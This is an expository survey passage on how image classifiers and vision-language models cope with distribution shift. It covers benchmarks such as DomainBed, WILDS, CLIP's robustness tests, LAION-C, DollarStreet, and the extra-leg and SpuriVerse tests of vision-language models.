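By 2020 there were dozens of such methods, and most papers reported an improvement over standard training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that some of these gains came from differences in network size, datasets and tuning. They built a common testing system, DomainBed, with nine training methods and seven image collections, each divided into several environments. One of the collections was Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images. They held out each environment in turn for testing, tried 20 random settings for every method,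 and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

The table gives average accuracy in the hidden environments. The CORAL method matches the mean and spread of the features across sources. The researchers chose the settings using held-out images from the training environments, except in the last column.

| Method | Seven datasets | Camera traps | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on test environment |
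|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.0 | 47.2 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 47.9 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 46.4 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

No method beat standard training's average by more than one point. IRM and Group DRO did worse than standard training mainly because of one large dataset, and on the other six their averages were within half a point of standard training's. Standard training also beat the best published results on the four datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. But they used a larger network than most earlier papers, which might have improved the older methods' results too.

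In DomainBed, the groups were the training environments, so Group DRO had no information about which images were exceptions to a shortcut. Its result here is therefore consistent with its success on CelebA.

The last two columns show why IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST disappeared. Held-out images from the training environments contain the same shortcut as the training images, so the settings that score best on them let the network use colour. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) also reports networks that did well on such images but badly in the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried choosing the settings by holding out one training environment at a time, but this gave lower accuracy overall.

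On camera traps, choosing settings with labelled images from the test environment raised the accuracy of standard training from 47.2% to 52.7%. Without such images, the best method designed to withstand a shift reached only 49.3%. This is not a fair comparison of methods, because a developer would not normally have labelled images from the test environment, but it suggests how useful those images can be. Careful training on pictures from the site also helped in tests of BioCLIP 2.

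Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned some of the datasets. They saw no strong reason to expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, and a developer who needed to classify cartoons could collect some to train on. They recommended more realistic tests, such as medical images from different hospitals.

### WILDS

In *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues assembled ten datasets with shifts from real use, six of them image datasets. They chose the splits and scores with specialists in each field. Three of the image datasets have since become standard tests. The table's counts of training and test sources come partly from *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), which uses the same splits.

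| | Camera traps | Tumour slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Name the animal (182 species) | Find tumour in a small patch of tissue | Name the building or land use (62 types) |
| Training images | 243 cameras | 3 hospitals | Before 2013 |
| Test images | 48 other cameras | 1 other hospital | 2016 and later |
| Score | F1, averaged over species | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst of five regions |

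Averaging the score over species gives rare animals as much weight as common ones, which is useful because rare and endangered species matter most to biologists. The satellite test scores a model on its worst region because some regions supply far fewer images than others. In one example, accuracy on the later images was 55.3% for the Americas but 32.8% for Africa.

On all ten datasets, networks with standard training did substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution, and existing methods meant to withstand a shift did not close the gap. Miller and colleagues found that on the tumour slides, the drop in performance varied widely even between networks with similar scores on slides from the original hospitals.

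WILDS can't be used to estimate how often a shift does harm, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets where performance dropped. They left out several where the change of setting made little difference, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places.

Later methods have brought some improvement, but not consistently. *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (2023) tested a newer method on four of the datasets. On satellite images, only the new method had a higher average accuracy than standard training. On camera traps, it did worse than an earlier method. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) starts from CLIP, the network trained to match pictures with captions, and reports consistent gains on satellite images. However, it describes a test on 17 held-out countries, and Koh and colleagues split the images by date, so the scores may not be comparable.

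### Why the methods fell short

Three hospitals are very few from which to learn what varies between hospitals. For simple linear classifiers, Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2020 that IRM is sure to find the right solution only if there are more training environments than shortcut features, as *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports. With three hospitals, that allows for at most two shortcuts, but stain, scanner and mix of patients already make three things that may differ. Arjovsky and colleagues' own theory is at least as demanding. It requires roughly

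*d* − *r* + *d*/*r*

environments, where *d* is the number of input features and *r* the number of independent combinations of them that the method keeps. For 100 features and 10 combinations, that is about 100 environments. Two were enough in their own experiments, and they suggest that some problems are easier than the theory implies.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) may fail even with enough training environments. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* finds that the practical version of IRM can learn a shortcut when each environment supplies too few images, even though its penalty is close to zero. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple case in which IRM selects a classifier that does worse in new environments than another it could have selected.

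IRM has a further problem with large networks, which Sagawa and colleagues also found with Group DRO. A network that has memorised its training images has almost no loss in any environment. Changing the size of its scores would hardly affect that loss, so IRM's penalty is also close to zero, whichever cues the network uses.

The methods also address only some kinds of shift. When people label a photograph by looking at it, the right label is usually the same everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that standard training then has a good chance of working if the training images are varied enough. They expect IRM to be more useful when the label comes from something other than the image, for example when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. Most of DomainBed's datasets contain images that people labeled by looking at them, which may partly explain why IRM did not stand out.

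### Data augmentation and several shifts at once

Data augmentation randomly alters training images, for example by cropping, flipping or recolouring them, while keeping their labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think of it as removing features. If the same cow appears in many tints, tint no longer helps to identify it. All of their networks used augmentation, including the ones with standard training, except those trained on handwritten digits.

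Data augmentation works best when the alterations to the training images resemble the change that the network will encounter. DeepAugment and AugMix, for example, helped a great deal on corrupted images but hardly at all on ImageNetV2. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which a method that made networks more robust on an ordinary image benchmark consistently made them less robust on satellite images.

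Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, compared augmentation with purpose-built methods when several kinds of shift occur at once. They used five datasets in which they could control attributes such as colour, size or hairstyle. In some training sets, an attribute matched the label in 99% of images. In others, some values of an attribute were rare or missing. They also combined these shifts, and added the camera-trap, tumour and satellite datasets from WILDS. They tested 26 methods and trained over 100,000 models.

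Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones. Shortcuts were the most harmful, and adding rare or missing values to a shortcut hardly worsened the results.

The table shows average accuracy. "From scratch" means without earlier training on ImageNet. Every row except the last is for a ResNet-18, a small standard network.

| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, ImageNet first | WILDS, from scratch | WILDS, ImageNet first |
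|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Augmentation (average of four methods) | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| Single-source methods (average of four) | 63.2 | 80.7 | 53.4 | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | 63.3 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 64.4 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 57.9 |
| Standard training, vision transformer | 49.6 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 70.9 |

The researchers conclude that simple augmentation performs best overall on both artificial and real-world data. The results on the controlled datasets clearly support this. On the WILDS datasets, augmentation helped only networks pretrained on ImageNet, adding almost seven points. It lowered the average for networks trained from scratch by nearly three points, although the uncertainty is about two points for each method.

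Augmentation leads the single-source methods on WILDS by only half a point, well within the uncertainty. The two groups also overlap, because three of the single-source methods alter training images too. Two of them compute changes that are difficult for the network to handle, and the third learns its own alterations. The results are therefore much better evidence against IRM and Group DRO than against purpose-built methods in general.

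Pretraining on ImageNet improved the average for every method in the table, and a vision transformer with no special method had the best score on WILDS. The study also tested vision-language models without training them on these tasks. They averaged 32% on the WILDS datasets, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, reached 45%.

### Adaptation at test time

Unlike the methods described so far, which all train the network before it is used in a new setting, test-time adaptation adjusts the network using unlabelled images from that setting.

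Many networks contain normalisation layers, and a simple way to adapt such a network to new conditions is to update these layers using unlabelled images from those conditions. A normalisation layer subtracts a feature's average and divides by its typical spread, both calculated from the training images. Suppose a feature has an average of 10 and a spread of 4 in clear weather. If its value for a certain part of a cow is 14, the layer returns (14 − 10) / 4 = 1. Fog reduces contrast, so the average drops to 6, the spread to 2, and the value for the same part of the cow to 8. With the old average and spread, the layer returns (8 − 10) / 4 = −0.5, but with the average and spread of a batch of foggy images, it returns (8 − 6) / 2 = 1 again.

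The correction goes wrong if the batch differs from the training set for another reason. If nearly every picture from a camera shows the same species, the new averages partly reflect that species rather than the lighting, so adjusting for them can remove information the network needs.

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, which *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) describes as the most common tests in this field. It also tests on the camera-trap, tumour and satellite images from WILDS. It reports that after adaptation, accuracy on new images follows accuracy on familiar ones more closely, which would make accuracy estimates based on agreement between networks more reliable at a new site.

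## From 2021: training on web-scale data

Nearly all the networks in the studies of shifted test sets had been trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, so it was hard to tell whether their errors on new pictures came from a general weakness of neural networks or from fitting them to one dataset. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures from across the internet that could classify ImageNet's pictures without training on their labels.

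### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. The similarity of a picture and a text is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

OpenAI trained both networks together on 400 million pictures and the texts that accompanied them on the web. At each step, the networks received 32,768 pictures with their texts and had to match them up. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the similarity of picture *i* and text *j*, the loss for picture *i* is

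−ln( exp(*s*(*i*, *i*)/τ) / Σ_j exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)/τ) )

where τ is a small number that training also adjusts. The loss is low when a picture is much more similar to its own text than to the other 32,767. A second loss does the same for each text, comparing it with all the pictures.

To classify a picture, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the text most similar to the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task. Suppose the similarities are 0.30 for the dog and 0.25 for the cat, and τ is 0.01. The difference divided by τ is 5, so the dog gets *e*⁵ (about 148) times the weight of the cat, or a probability of 99.3%.

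In its introduction to the CLIP model, OpenAI compares a network trained for one benchmark to a student who has studied only past exam papers. If that is why such networks do worse in real use than on the benchmark, the score of a network that was not trained on the benchmark should be more reliable.

### Equal on ImageNet, far apart elsewhere

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* by comparing their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both classified 76.2% of ImageNet's validation images correctly.

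| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

Earlier results had given little reason to expect such differences between networks with the same ImageNet score. On ImageNetV2, the line fitted to standard networks predicts 64.2% accuracy for a network with this ImageNet score, and the ResNet-101 scored almost exactly that. CLIP scored about 6 points above the prediction, a difference called effective robustness. Among their 204 models, Taori and colleagues had found an effective robustness of at most 2.1 points on this test set.

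The difference on ImageNet-A is the largest in the table but the least informative. Hendrycks and colleagues built that dataset from pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and a ResNet-101 is a larger version of the same design. ObjectNet is a fairer test because its builders did not choose pictures based on how one network classified them.

Some of CLIP's advantage on other tests came from its ability to use each test's own class names. One set of video frames has a class for "person", which ImageNet lacks, so an ImageNet network is marked correct if it answers "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". When Radford and colleagues gave CLIP the test's own class names instead, its accuracy rose by 26.9 percentage points on the video frames. The same change added 2.3 points on ObjectNet.

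Training a new last layer for CLIP on ImageNet's labelled pictures raised its accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, and on ImageNetV2 by 5.8 points. But its accuracy fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. Almost all of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared, even though its accuracy on the shifted sets changed little on average. This is because the line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on the shifted sets predicts much higher accuracy on those sets for a network that scores 85.4% on ImageNet.

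Shortcuts may be one reason a gain on ImageNet does not carry over, but Radford and colleagues said they had no confident answer. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) later reported the somewhat more encouraging result that versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet lose some robustness but keep a significant part of it.

CLIP did poorly on some tasks. According to OpenAI, it was only slightly better than guessing at counting objects or judging how close the nearest car was. It scored 88% on MNIST's handwritten digits, compared with 99.75% for people, even though much simpler programs can read these digits. OpenAI's explanation was that CLIP still does poorly on kinds of pictures that its training data did not cover.

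*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that all the CLIP models it tested had higher effective robustness than standard networks on natural shifts, such as new photographs and sketches. On its other tests, however, CLIP was generally no more robust than the corresponding standard networks.

### Variety, captions and overlap

CLIP differed from earlier networks in its pictures, its captions and its loss function, so its scores could not show which of these had helped. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested them separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. In one experiment, they kept ImageNet's pictures and replaced only the class labels. Many of the pictures came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags and trained CLIP on that text instead.

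This network was trained with captions but was no more robust than a standard ImageNet network, which suggests that captions do not make a network robust. *Interpreting CLIP* likewise finds that CLIP models trained on these captions have no effective robustness and typically lose more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets. Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause of CLIP's robustness was the variety of its training pictures, and that the captions, the loss function and the amount of data contributed little. Their conclusion about the amount of data fits Taori and colleagues' finding that 300 million extra pictures gave a ResNet-101 no effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

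Training on varied images could help a network learn features that work even on kinds of images it has never seen. It could also help just because the training data includes the kinds of images in the test sets, such as drawings.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations. They took LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and removed the pictures most similar to the test sets until the rest were about as similar to those sets as ImageNet's training pictures are. CLIP models trained on the remaining pictures did worse on some test sets, but their overall accuracy remained high. Close matches between training and test pictures therefore explain only part of CLIP's advantage.

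For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted web pictures by style and trained CLIP only on natural photographs, leaving out drawings, paintings and other renditions. The resulting model was much less accurate on renditions than CLIP normally is. They concluded that much of CLIP's success on test sets of renditions comes from training on pictures in the same style.

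The two results are compatible because the experiments removed different pictures. If the test image is a sketch of a banana, the first kind of filtering might remove similar sketches of bananas from the training data, but would leave photographs of bananas and sketches of other things, and CLIP could combine what it had learned from each. The second kind would leave photographs of bananas but no sketches of anything. CLIP seems able to recognise a familiar object in a familiar style without having seen that combination, but has much more trouble with a style that is missing entirely from its training data.

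The second experiment is less informative about ObjectNet, whose pictures are all photographs. Images are fairly easy to filter by style, but nobody has an equally clear rule for removing every photograph with an unusual viewpoint or an unexpected background. It is therefore still uncertain how much of CLIP's lead on ObjectNet comes from having been trained on such photographs.

### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found examples of ImageNet-C's kinds of damage in LAION. In *LAION-C*, they set out to make a cleaner test, using pictures that are unlikely to exist on the web.

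They designed six stranger distortions, each with five levels of severity.

| Distortion | How it changes the picture | Mildest → strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar average colour | 4 × 4 → 28 × 28 tiles |
| Glitched | Slides rectangular regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart | 4 → 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, roughly vertical strokes | 224 → 60 columns of strokes |
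| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars | Hides 62% → 93% of the object |
| Stickers | Covers it with small patches of other photographs | Hides 66% → 92% of the object |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate squares of a grid lighter and darker | Brightness change of 50 → up to 255, on a scale of 0 to 255 |

Li and colleagues applied these to 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, producing about 131,000 distorted pictures. To make the task practical for people, they merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat, chair and fruit. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

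Two measurements support the claim that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar. The first used a CLIP network to turn the pictures into features, then measured the distance between collections. LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C was about 40. Networks also did much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, but this is weaker evidence, because even a familiar distortion can make a picture hard to recognize if it destroys most of the object.

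To check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information, they trained one large vision transformer on distorted pictures from ImageNet's training set. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched pictures, and stayed above 99% on undistorted pictures. Most of its earlier mistakes on these two distortions therefore came from misreading information that was still there, although that information may have included the background as well as the object.

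### Networks and people

OpenAI's researchers had already compared CLIP with people on a set of 37 cat and dog breeds. CLIP was right 93.5% of the time, while five people averaged 53.7%, or 75.7% after seeing one example of each breed. The test mostly measured knowledge of breed names. In LAION-C's task everyone knows what a dog or a chair is, so the comparison depends more on seeing the object.

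Li and colleagues tested 19 students in a dark room. Each student saw 600 pictures for 2.5 seconds each, and had two seconds after each one to click on one of 16 icons. Students earned a small bonus for high scores. They practised beforehand, but on different distortions.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the five severity levels. The EVA networks are large vision transformers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro are general-purpose models that answer in text.

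| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
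| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best networks now match or beat the best human observers on unfamiliar distortions, though people were far ahead only a few years earlier. The averages support this, and the ResNet-50's score shows how much has changed. But the networks' lead comes from three of the six distortions. On mosaics, the best person was still more than four points ahead of both EVA networks, and on vertical lines and glitched pictures, the best network and the best person were within three points of each other.

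The "best person" row also probably combines several students, since each student saw only two of the distortions and 55.2% is the average of the six best scores. That makes it a demanding standard for the networks. But the students had to answer within seconds, and the distorted pictures came from ImageNet, where most of the networks had trained on more than a million other photographs.

The networks' large leads on shapes and stickers may come partly from shortcuts. At the strongest levels these distortions hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that some vision transformers then use whatever background is still visible. A strip of water is good evidence for a boat when the only alternatives are 15 other classes. They also suggest that learning to fill in hidden parts of pictures may have prepared some networks for covered objects. The results for BEiT-v2, which learned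 this way, give this idea mixed support. Its larger version scored 43.8% on stickers, better than any person, but only 11.8% on shapes.

People and networks also tended to make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

where *p*_o is how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same picture, and *p*_e is how often this would happen by chance. If a person is right half the time and a network 70% of the time, *p*_e is 0.5. If they are both right or both wrong on 65% of the pictures, κ is 0.3. Two observers with exactly the same mistakes would have a κ of 1. Between people and networks it was at most about 0.45, much the same as for older networks. The new ones had become more accurate without becoming more like people, so a person's sense of which pictures are easy is still a poor guide to where a network will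 fail.

LAION-C leaves out much of what makes a real scene complex. Li and colleagues checked its photographs by hand and removed any that contained an object from another of the 16 classes. The networks did not have to find an object among others, and the correct answer was always one of the 16 classes. Shapes and stickers come closest to real clutter, but they are small pieces scattered at random, while a branch or a piece of furniture usually hides one connected part of an object. The results are good evidence that large networks can cope with kinds of image damage that were probably absent from their training data. They are little evidence of how well a network would do in a crowded kitchen, where it may need to find a partly hidden pan of a type that was rare in its training data.

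### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Earlier tests of background reliance mostly used ImageNet classes and looked for shortcuts learned by networks trained on ImageNet. A network trained on web data could learn different ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues built a test called CounterAnimal to find them, described in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). They sorted photographs of each kind of animal by background, then kept pairs of backgrounds on which a CLIP model's accuracy differed widely, such as snow and grass for polar bears.

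Other CLIP models, with different designs and training data, also did worse on the unusual backgrounds, so the first model's mistakes are unlikely to be a quirk of one training run. Networks trained on ImageNet lost much less accuracy, but this doesn't show that they rely less on backgrounds in general, because Wang and colleagues had picked pairs that gave CLIP trouble. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, because its images were picked for fooling a network trained on ImageNet.

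Larger CLIP models and models trained on better-filtered data lost less accuracy, but the problem remained. It is likely to persist because most web photographs of polar bears also show snow. A network trained on more photographs collected in the same way can still learn to rely on the snow, just as one trained on pictures of cows in pastures can learn to rely on the grass.

CLIP was also still vulnerable to changes in lighting and in an object's pose, size and position, according to several studies cited in *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2024).

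### Household objects around the world

Richards and colleagues studied a shift that occurs naturally, because people in different parts of the world own different versions of the same household objects and keep them in different surroundings. The researchers used two collections in which households photographed and labelled their own belongings. DollarStreet has 38,000 pictures from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six regions.

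They tested 98 networks, from small ResNets to CLIP models trained on two billion images. For each test set, they fitted a line to estimate how much accuracy rose with each additional percentage point of ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | Points gained per ImageNet point | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 0.53 | 18.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 | 37.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 1.37 | 63.0 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 51.8 |
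| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 73.4 |

Accuracy on the standard shifted sets therefore rose about two and a half times as fast as accuracy on household objects. The total gain on GeoDE was 33.5 points, which was larger than the gain on DollarStreet but about half the average gain on the shifted sets. Richards and colleagues report that Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) also found that better ImageNet scores did not improve results on datasets from outside the web.

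The researchers also found that accuracy was highest in Europe and lowest in Africa. On DollarStreet, the gap between the two regions, estimated from fitted lines, grew from 5.4 points for the weakest networks to 19.1 points for the best. Accuracy improved in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe.

The tripling looks large partly because it is measured from the weakest networks, which recognise very little in any region and so have a small gap between regions. ResNets already had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the gap was 5.0 points for ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model, and accuracy on the standard tests did not predict whether the gap would shrink. It is safer to conclude that years of progress on ImageNet and the datasets derived from it failed to close the gap between regions.

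Larger networks and larger training sets did not close the gap either. On average it seemed to grow with scale, but the results were too uncertain to establish a trend. Most of the data augmentation methods and similar techniques tested narrowed the gap on one collection and widened it on the other. AugMix narrowed it on both, by one to two points.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of training pictures matters more. DINOv2, whose developers selected its training data more carefully, had the smallest gap on GeoDE (2.5 points) despite its moderate size. Richards and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained vision transformer on DollarStreet pictures, much as Kirichenko and colleagues had done to correct shortcuts.

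| | DollarStreet accuracy | DollarStreet regional gap | GeoDE accuracy | GeoDE regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 23.5% | 17.1 | 65.4% | 4.9 |
| After retraining | 76.8% | 5.5 | 77.0% | 1.6 |

A gain of 53 points on DollarStreet is surprisingly large for a change to one layer, and part of it probably has little to do with geography. Before retraining, the network could only output ImageNet's labels, which the researchers had matched to DollarStreet's categories as best they could. Retraining also fitted the network to DollarStreet's own categories. Imperfect matching could be one reason accuracy on DollarStreet had risen so slowly with ImageNet accuracy.

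The GeoDE results are better evidence because the network had not trained on any GeoDE pictures. Its accuracy improved there too, and the difference between regions fell by two thirds. The network evidently already had the features needed to recognise many of these objects, but its last layer had learned to weight them for the objects in ImageNet's photographs. Richards and colleagues could test this only on the few dozen categories that the two collections share. They regard building a web-scale training set that represents the world's regions fairly as an open problem.

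## From 2023: vision-language models and robots

CLIP can only compare a picture with texts that someone supplies. From about 2023, models that write their own answers became common. These models still misread unfamiliar pictures, and they can answer mostly from what they learned from text, even when the picture contradicts it.

### From a picture to a written answer

A typical vision-language model joins an image encoder, often CLIP's or a similar one, to a language model. The encoder turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, and a small connecting layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted picture together with the user's question and writes the answer one piece of text at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece.

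*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of building a vision-language model. Developers either attach an image encoder to a language model trained on text alone, or train one model on text and pictures together. Either way, the model learns from text that chickens have two legs, so it can answer a question about how many legs a chicken has without using the picture.

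Removing the images from a benchmark is one way to measure how much a model can answer without them. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested nine models this way on two sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMBench, which mostly tests perception, average accuracy fell from 88% to about 41%. On MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions with ten options each, it fell only from 36% to 24%, while random guessing would score 10%. Much of a model's score on MMMU-Pro is therefore weak evidence of how well it sees.

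Knowledge from text usually helps, but it can outweigh the picture. Suppose a model has to decide whether a dog has four legs or five:

odds of five legs = odds before seeing the picture × strength of the evidence in the picture

If the odds of a five-legged dog are 1 to 10,000 based on text, and the evidence in the picture favors five legs by 500 to 1, the combined odds are 1 to 20, and the model answers "four" with 95% confidence. Language models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but it shows how a model can register a fifth leg and still give the wrong number. Relying on the text odds this way would be sensible for ordinary photographs, where an apparent fifth leg is nearly always a tail, a shadow or part of another dog, but it leads to errors when the picture really is unusual.

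### Animals with an extra leg

Vo and colleagues tested this with pictures of familiar things altered in one detail. They used an image generator to add a leg to each of 91 animals, giving three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and discarded pictures in which the extra leg was unclear. They also changed logos, flags and board games. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

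They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five models identified and counted everything correctly in unaltered pictures. The table gives their average accuracy in the main test.

| Pictures | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 273 | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos with a changed detail | 207 | 6.1% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 120 | 9.3% |
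| Chessboards with a piece removed or replaced | 144 | 26.3% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 84 | 2.3% |
| Patterned grids with one odd cell | 168 | 22.4% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 396 | 50.9% |

The average of the seven rows is 17%. This slightly overstates performance, because the illusions were yes-or-no questions that a model could get right half the time by guessing. Without them, the average is 11%. People who answered under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

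Most of the wrong answers were the ones a person would give from memory. Across all the tasks, 76% of answers matched the usual number or the well-known answer. The models had evidently also learned the standard answers to famous optical illusions. They were right on 51% of the illusions overall, which implies about 78% on the originals, but on only 24% of the altered versions, in which, for example, two circles that normally only look different in size really were different.

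The models also did badly when the answer was not a number. They answered questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" correctly for every original picture but for only 25% of the altered ones.

o4-mini had the highest average of the five, at 20%. Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025, behaved similarly. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these, so 20% should not be read as the current limit. Some older models already did better. Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, which their developers had trained to count, averaged 36%, and gave the expected wrong answer less than half as often.

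### Is the language model to blame?

A wrong count could mean that the encoder's output didn't include the extra leg, or that the language model didn't use that information. Vo and colleagues tested this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the encoder's output alone. The probe counted legs with 95% accuracy, so the output contained enough information to answer the question.

This is good evidence, but it has two weaknesses. The encoders of the five commercial models are not public, so the probe presumably used encoders from other models. A probe trained for one task can also pick up cues that a general model is unlikely to use, such as faint traces that an image generator may leave where it has added a leg.

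A second experiment points more directly to expectations learned from text. When the researchers labeled each picture with its subject's name, such as "Adidas" above a shoe logo with four stripes instead of three, accuracy fell by another two to six points. The name added no information about the stripes pictured, but it made the usual number easier to recall.

The background had a larger effect. When Vo and colleagues removed it, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38% and the share of expected wrong answers fell from 76% to 35%. A car around a badge makes the brand easier to recognise, and a model that recognises the brand is more likely to give the usual count. Grass makes the answer "cow" more likely in a similar way, but here the models recognised the object correctly and got a detail wrong.

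Removing the background also exposed ordinary counting errors. The share of answers that were neither correct nor the expected wrong answer rose from about 7% to about 27%. Expectations therefore explain many of the failures, but a model without them would still have made plenty of mistakes.

Not all the expectations come from text, and a regular picture can apparently create one by itself. The patterned grids were new, so the models could not have read about them. Each cell contained a number of dots or strokes that followed from its position, except for one odd cell. In 43% of cases, the models answered questions about that cell with the number that would have fit the pattern.

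Telling the models to check their answers or to rely only on the picture helped very little. Showing them examples of altered pictures with the correct count did not help either, and some models replied that the examples looked wrong.

### Misleading cues in real photographs

A five-legged puma is a good test of whether a model uses what is in the image, but such images are rare in practice. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts that cause errors on ordinary photographs. They began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o proposed a misleading cue for each error where it could find one, and people accepted 194 of these proposals. In one example, an umbrella suggests rain although the sun is shining, and in another, a person walking with ski poles seems to be skiing.

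For each question, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it to check that the cue caused the error. They kept a question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower when the cue was present. This left 124 different cues, which make up the SpuriVerse benchmark.

They tested 15 models. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in per cent.

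| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

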